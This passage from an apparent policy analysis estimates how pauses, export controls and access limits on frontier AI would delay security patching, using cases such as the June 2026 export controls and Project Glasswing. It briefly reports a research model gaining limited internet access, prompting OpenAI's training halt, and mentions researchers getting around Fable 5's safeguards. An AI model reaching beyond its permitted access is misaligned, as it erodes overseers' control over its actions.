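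The findings that Anthropic has yet to report could take even longer to clear. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its 23,019 candidate findings at its pace so far. By November it had 37,966 candidates and was sending reports somewhat more slowly, so the same calculation gives more than four years for the unsent ones. Many of those will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but checking them could keep reviewers busy throughout any pause that people have seriously proposed.

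A better model might still find a flaw so serious that maintainers should fix it first. If the model's patches took half as long to review and release, maintainers might clear the open reports in about 22 months instead of 45.

Money could also speed up the fixes. Pesoli and colleagues assume that experts cost $100 to $250 an hour. If each open report took one to five working days to fix, which is a guess, fixing all 4,458 would cost between $3.6 million and $45 million. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That could pay for most of the work under all but the most expensive assumptions. But it could not so easily secure more time from the few people who know a project well enough to accept a stranger's patch.

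In the five-part estimate, patching accounts for a quarter of the year's hardening, so patching 50% faster would add about 12% to the total. That would offset all of the hardening a 12-month halt would postpone under the low estimate, but less than half under the high estimate.

### Pauses of 6, 12 and 24 months

Being six months behind postpones 11 to 27% of the work, so each month behind costs about 1.9 to 4.5%. This assumes that the loss grows evenly with the gap, which is another guess. The same rule can then cover each kind of pause:

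- In a halt on training, defenders fall one month further behind every month.
- If the halt exempts defensive work, developers can still train models to find, patch and translate code, and defenders fall behind 30 to 70% as fast (a guess).
- If a rule only slows automated AI research, progress continues at half to three quarters of its usual speed (a guess).
- Under an access restriction, excluded defenders use open-weight models, which are four to eight months behind. Developers keep improving both kinds, so the gap stays the same.
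- Under a limit on computing power for running models, defenders can do between a half and a fifth as much as now (a guess). By the figures from Lyptus Research, cutting a budget to a fifth is like going back ten months, and halving it is like going back about four.

The table shows how much hardening would remain undone at the end of the pause, measured in months of normal work. At the high rate, the calculated loss would eventually exceed 100% of a month's work during a two-year pause, so each month's loss is capped at 70%, the share of the work that isn't installation.

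| Kind of pause | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on training | 0.3–0.8 | 1.4–3.2 | 5–11 |
| Halt that exempts defensive work | 0.1–0.6 | 0.4–2.2 | 2–9 |
| Slower automated research | 0.1–0.4 | 0.3–1.6 | 1–6 |
| Access restriction, for those excluded | 0.5–2.1 | 0.9–4.3 | 2–9 |
| Limit on running models | 0.5–2.7 | 1.0–5.3 | 2–11 |

A halt on training delays little hardening at first, because defenders begin it with the newest models. Doubling its length roughly quadruples the hardening lost, because the gap between the models defenders have and those they would have had keeps widening. An access restriction or a limit on computing power reduces hardening from the first day. For a six-month measure, defenders should therefore prefer a halt on training to losing the models they have. The halt becomes worse for them than the access restriction only after 8 to 16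 months, when its average gap reaches the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail the newest ones.

Defensive work would be much easier to exempt from a limit on running models than from a halt on training. A regulator could let a hospital supplier or a maintainer scan code without counting it toward the limit, which would prevent most of the delay to hardening. Training is harder to exempt because a model trained to find flaws for a maintainer can also find them for an attacker. If regulators refused to exempt such models, the exemption would prevent little of the delay.

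The table leaves out the time after a pause. When training resumed after a 12-month pause, models would still be a year behind, and work that depends on them would continue to be delayed until developers caught up. But no work would be delayed by more than the length of the pause, and installation would hardly be delayed at all.

These figures measure unfinished work, and how dangerous that is depends on what attackers can use in the meantime. A halt that binds every developer also holds attackers back. If a halt binds only American companies, open-weight developers elsewhere could overtake them, and defenders would lose their head start. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* pointed out that a Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, launched a platform resembling Mythos in June. Delaying two months' work under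 a universal halt may therefore do less harm than delaying one month's work under a halt that rivals ignore.

### The June export controls

The closest thing to a test of an access restriction began on the evening of June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so American defenders lost access too. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

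Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ITPro. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

The government relaxed the order in stages. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was then still trying to give more of its Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5.

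Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on fixing. The June open letter predicted harm to defenders but gave no count of lost fixes. Anthropic's dashboard can't show a dip because the company did not update it between May and late August. The average pace over that period, 103 fixes a month, was slightly higher than the pace afterwards, which suggests any dip was small. But maintainers fixing flaws they had known about since May had little need for a model released in June.

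Defenders who fell four to eight months behind for 19 days lost between one and seven days' work, according to the rule behind the table. The true figure was probably near or below the bottom of that range. Anthropic had released the models only days before the order, so few defenders had built their work around them, and those who had could go back to the model they had used the week before.

The episode is better evidence of how access restrictions work than of how much harm they do, and it doesn't show what a halt on training would do. A government can impose a restriction within hours, and a rule aimed at foreigners can remove a tool from everyone. Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic added filters that pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, and it admitted that they would catch some harmless ones. A research manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that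 security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on a service that could disappear. That is one person's impression, but it supports Pesoli and colleagues' argument from May that defenders can't safely rely on a few frontier companies.

### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's halt

Project Glasswing's limited release lasted much longer, from April 7 to October 6, and could have been a good test of whether only the best model can find many of the remaining flaws. If so, the partners should have fixed far more than similar companies outside the programme.

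Some evidence suggests that the partners fixed more flaws than before. According to Anthropic, Oracle, one of the partners, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Epoch AI tracked CVE records from 21 well-known software organisations and found that the monthly number rated high or critical rose to more than 3.5 times its previous peak after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At least eight of the 21, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, had access to Mythos Preview through one of the launch partners.

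Nobody has published a comparison of Glasswing partners with non-partners. Other models were improving at the same time, and companies outside the programme were also searching their code, many of them with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also chose partners with large security teams, which would probably have fixed more flaws in any case. Glasswing therefore shows that well-staffed software owners can fix flaws much faster with a strong model, but not how many of those fixes depended on having it. A pause in early 2026 would have postponed roughly that number.

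Among these cases, only OpenAI's halt actually stopped frontier training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Customers could still use the models it had already released.

An eleven-day halt is too short to reveal anything about hardening. Even if every developer had stopped, the loss would have been one or two hours' work, by the rule behind the table. The effect would appear much later, when a model that might have found new flaws reached defenders eleven days late, and nobody could distinguish that delay from delays with other causes. The halt shows that a developer can stop its most advanced training without taking anything away from defenders, and can resume it later. It leaves open how a year-long halt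 would affect the supply of cheaper models, and whether defenders would use the time to fix more flaws.

### Measurements that would narrow the ranges

The most valuable measurement would be the share of serious flaws that only a newer model can find. Researchers could run Claude Opus 4.6 and the best current model on the same version of Firefox, in Mozilla's finished harness, until each finds almost nothing new. The share found only by the newer model would give the first real estimate for the second row of the five-part table. The choice between 3% and 30% for that row affects the total more than any other guess. Repeating the test on a hospital records system and a little-known library would show whether browsers are unusual.

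Anthropic could settle much of the uncertainty about its backlog by having experts check a random sample of 200 of the 4,458 open reports. They could then estimate, to within about seven percentage points, what share of the reports need a fix. If the company also published the date of every patch, including those for flaws whose details are still secret, researchers could see whether fixing slowed between June 12 and July 1.

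A trial could measure how much a better model helps maintainers fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic or GitHub would attach a patch from last year's model to a random half of a set of reports, and a patch from the newest model to the other half. They would then record how many hours the maintainers spent and how long each fix took to reach a release. A third group, with patches that paid engineers had checked first, would show whether paying for those checks helps as much as using a better model.

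Researchers can find much of the data they need to answer the Glasswing question in public CVE records. They could match each partner with a similar company outside the programme and compare how many old flaws each fixed between April and October. Patch installation is the largest poorly measured part of the estimate. Software companies with automatic updates usually know how many machines run each version, and they could publish those numbers for hospitals, utilities and other critical users without naming them.
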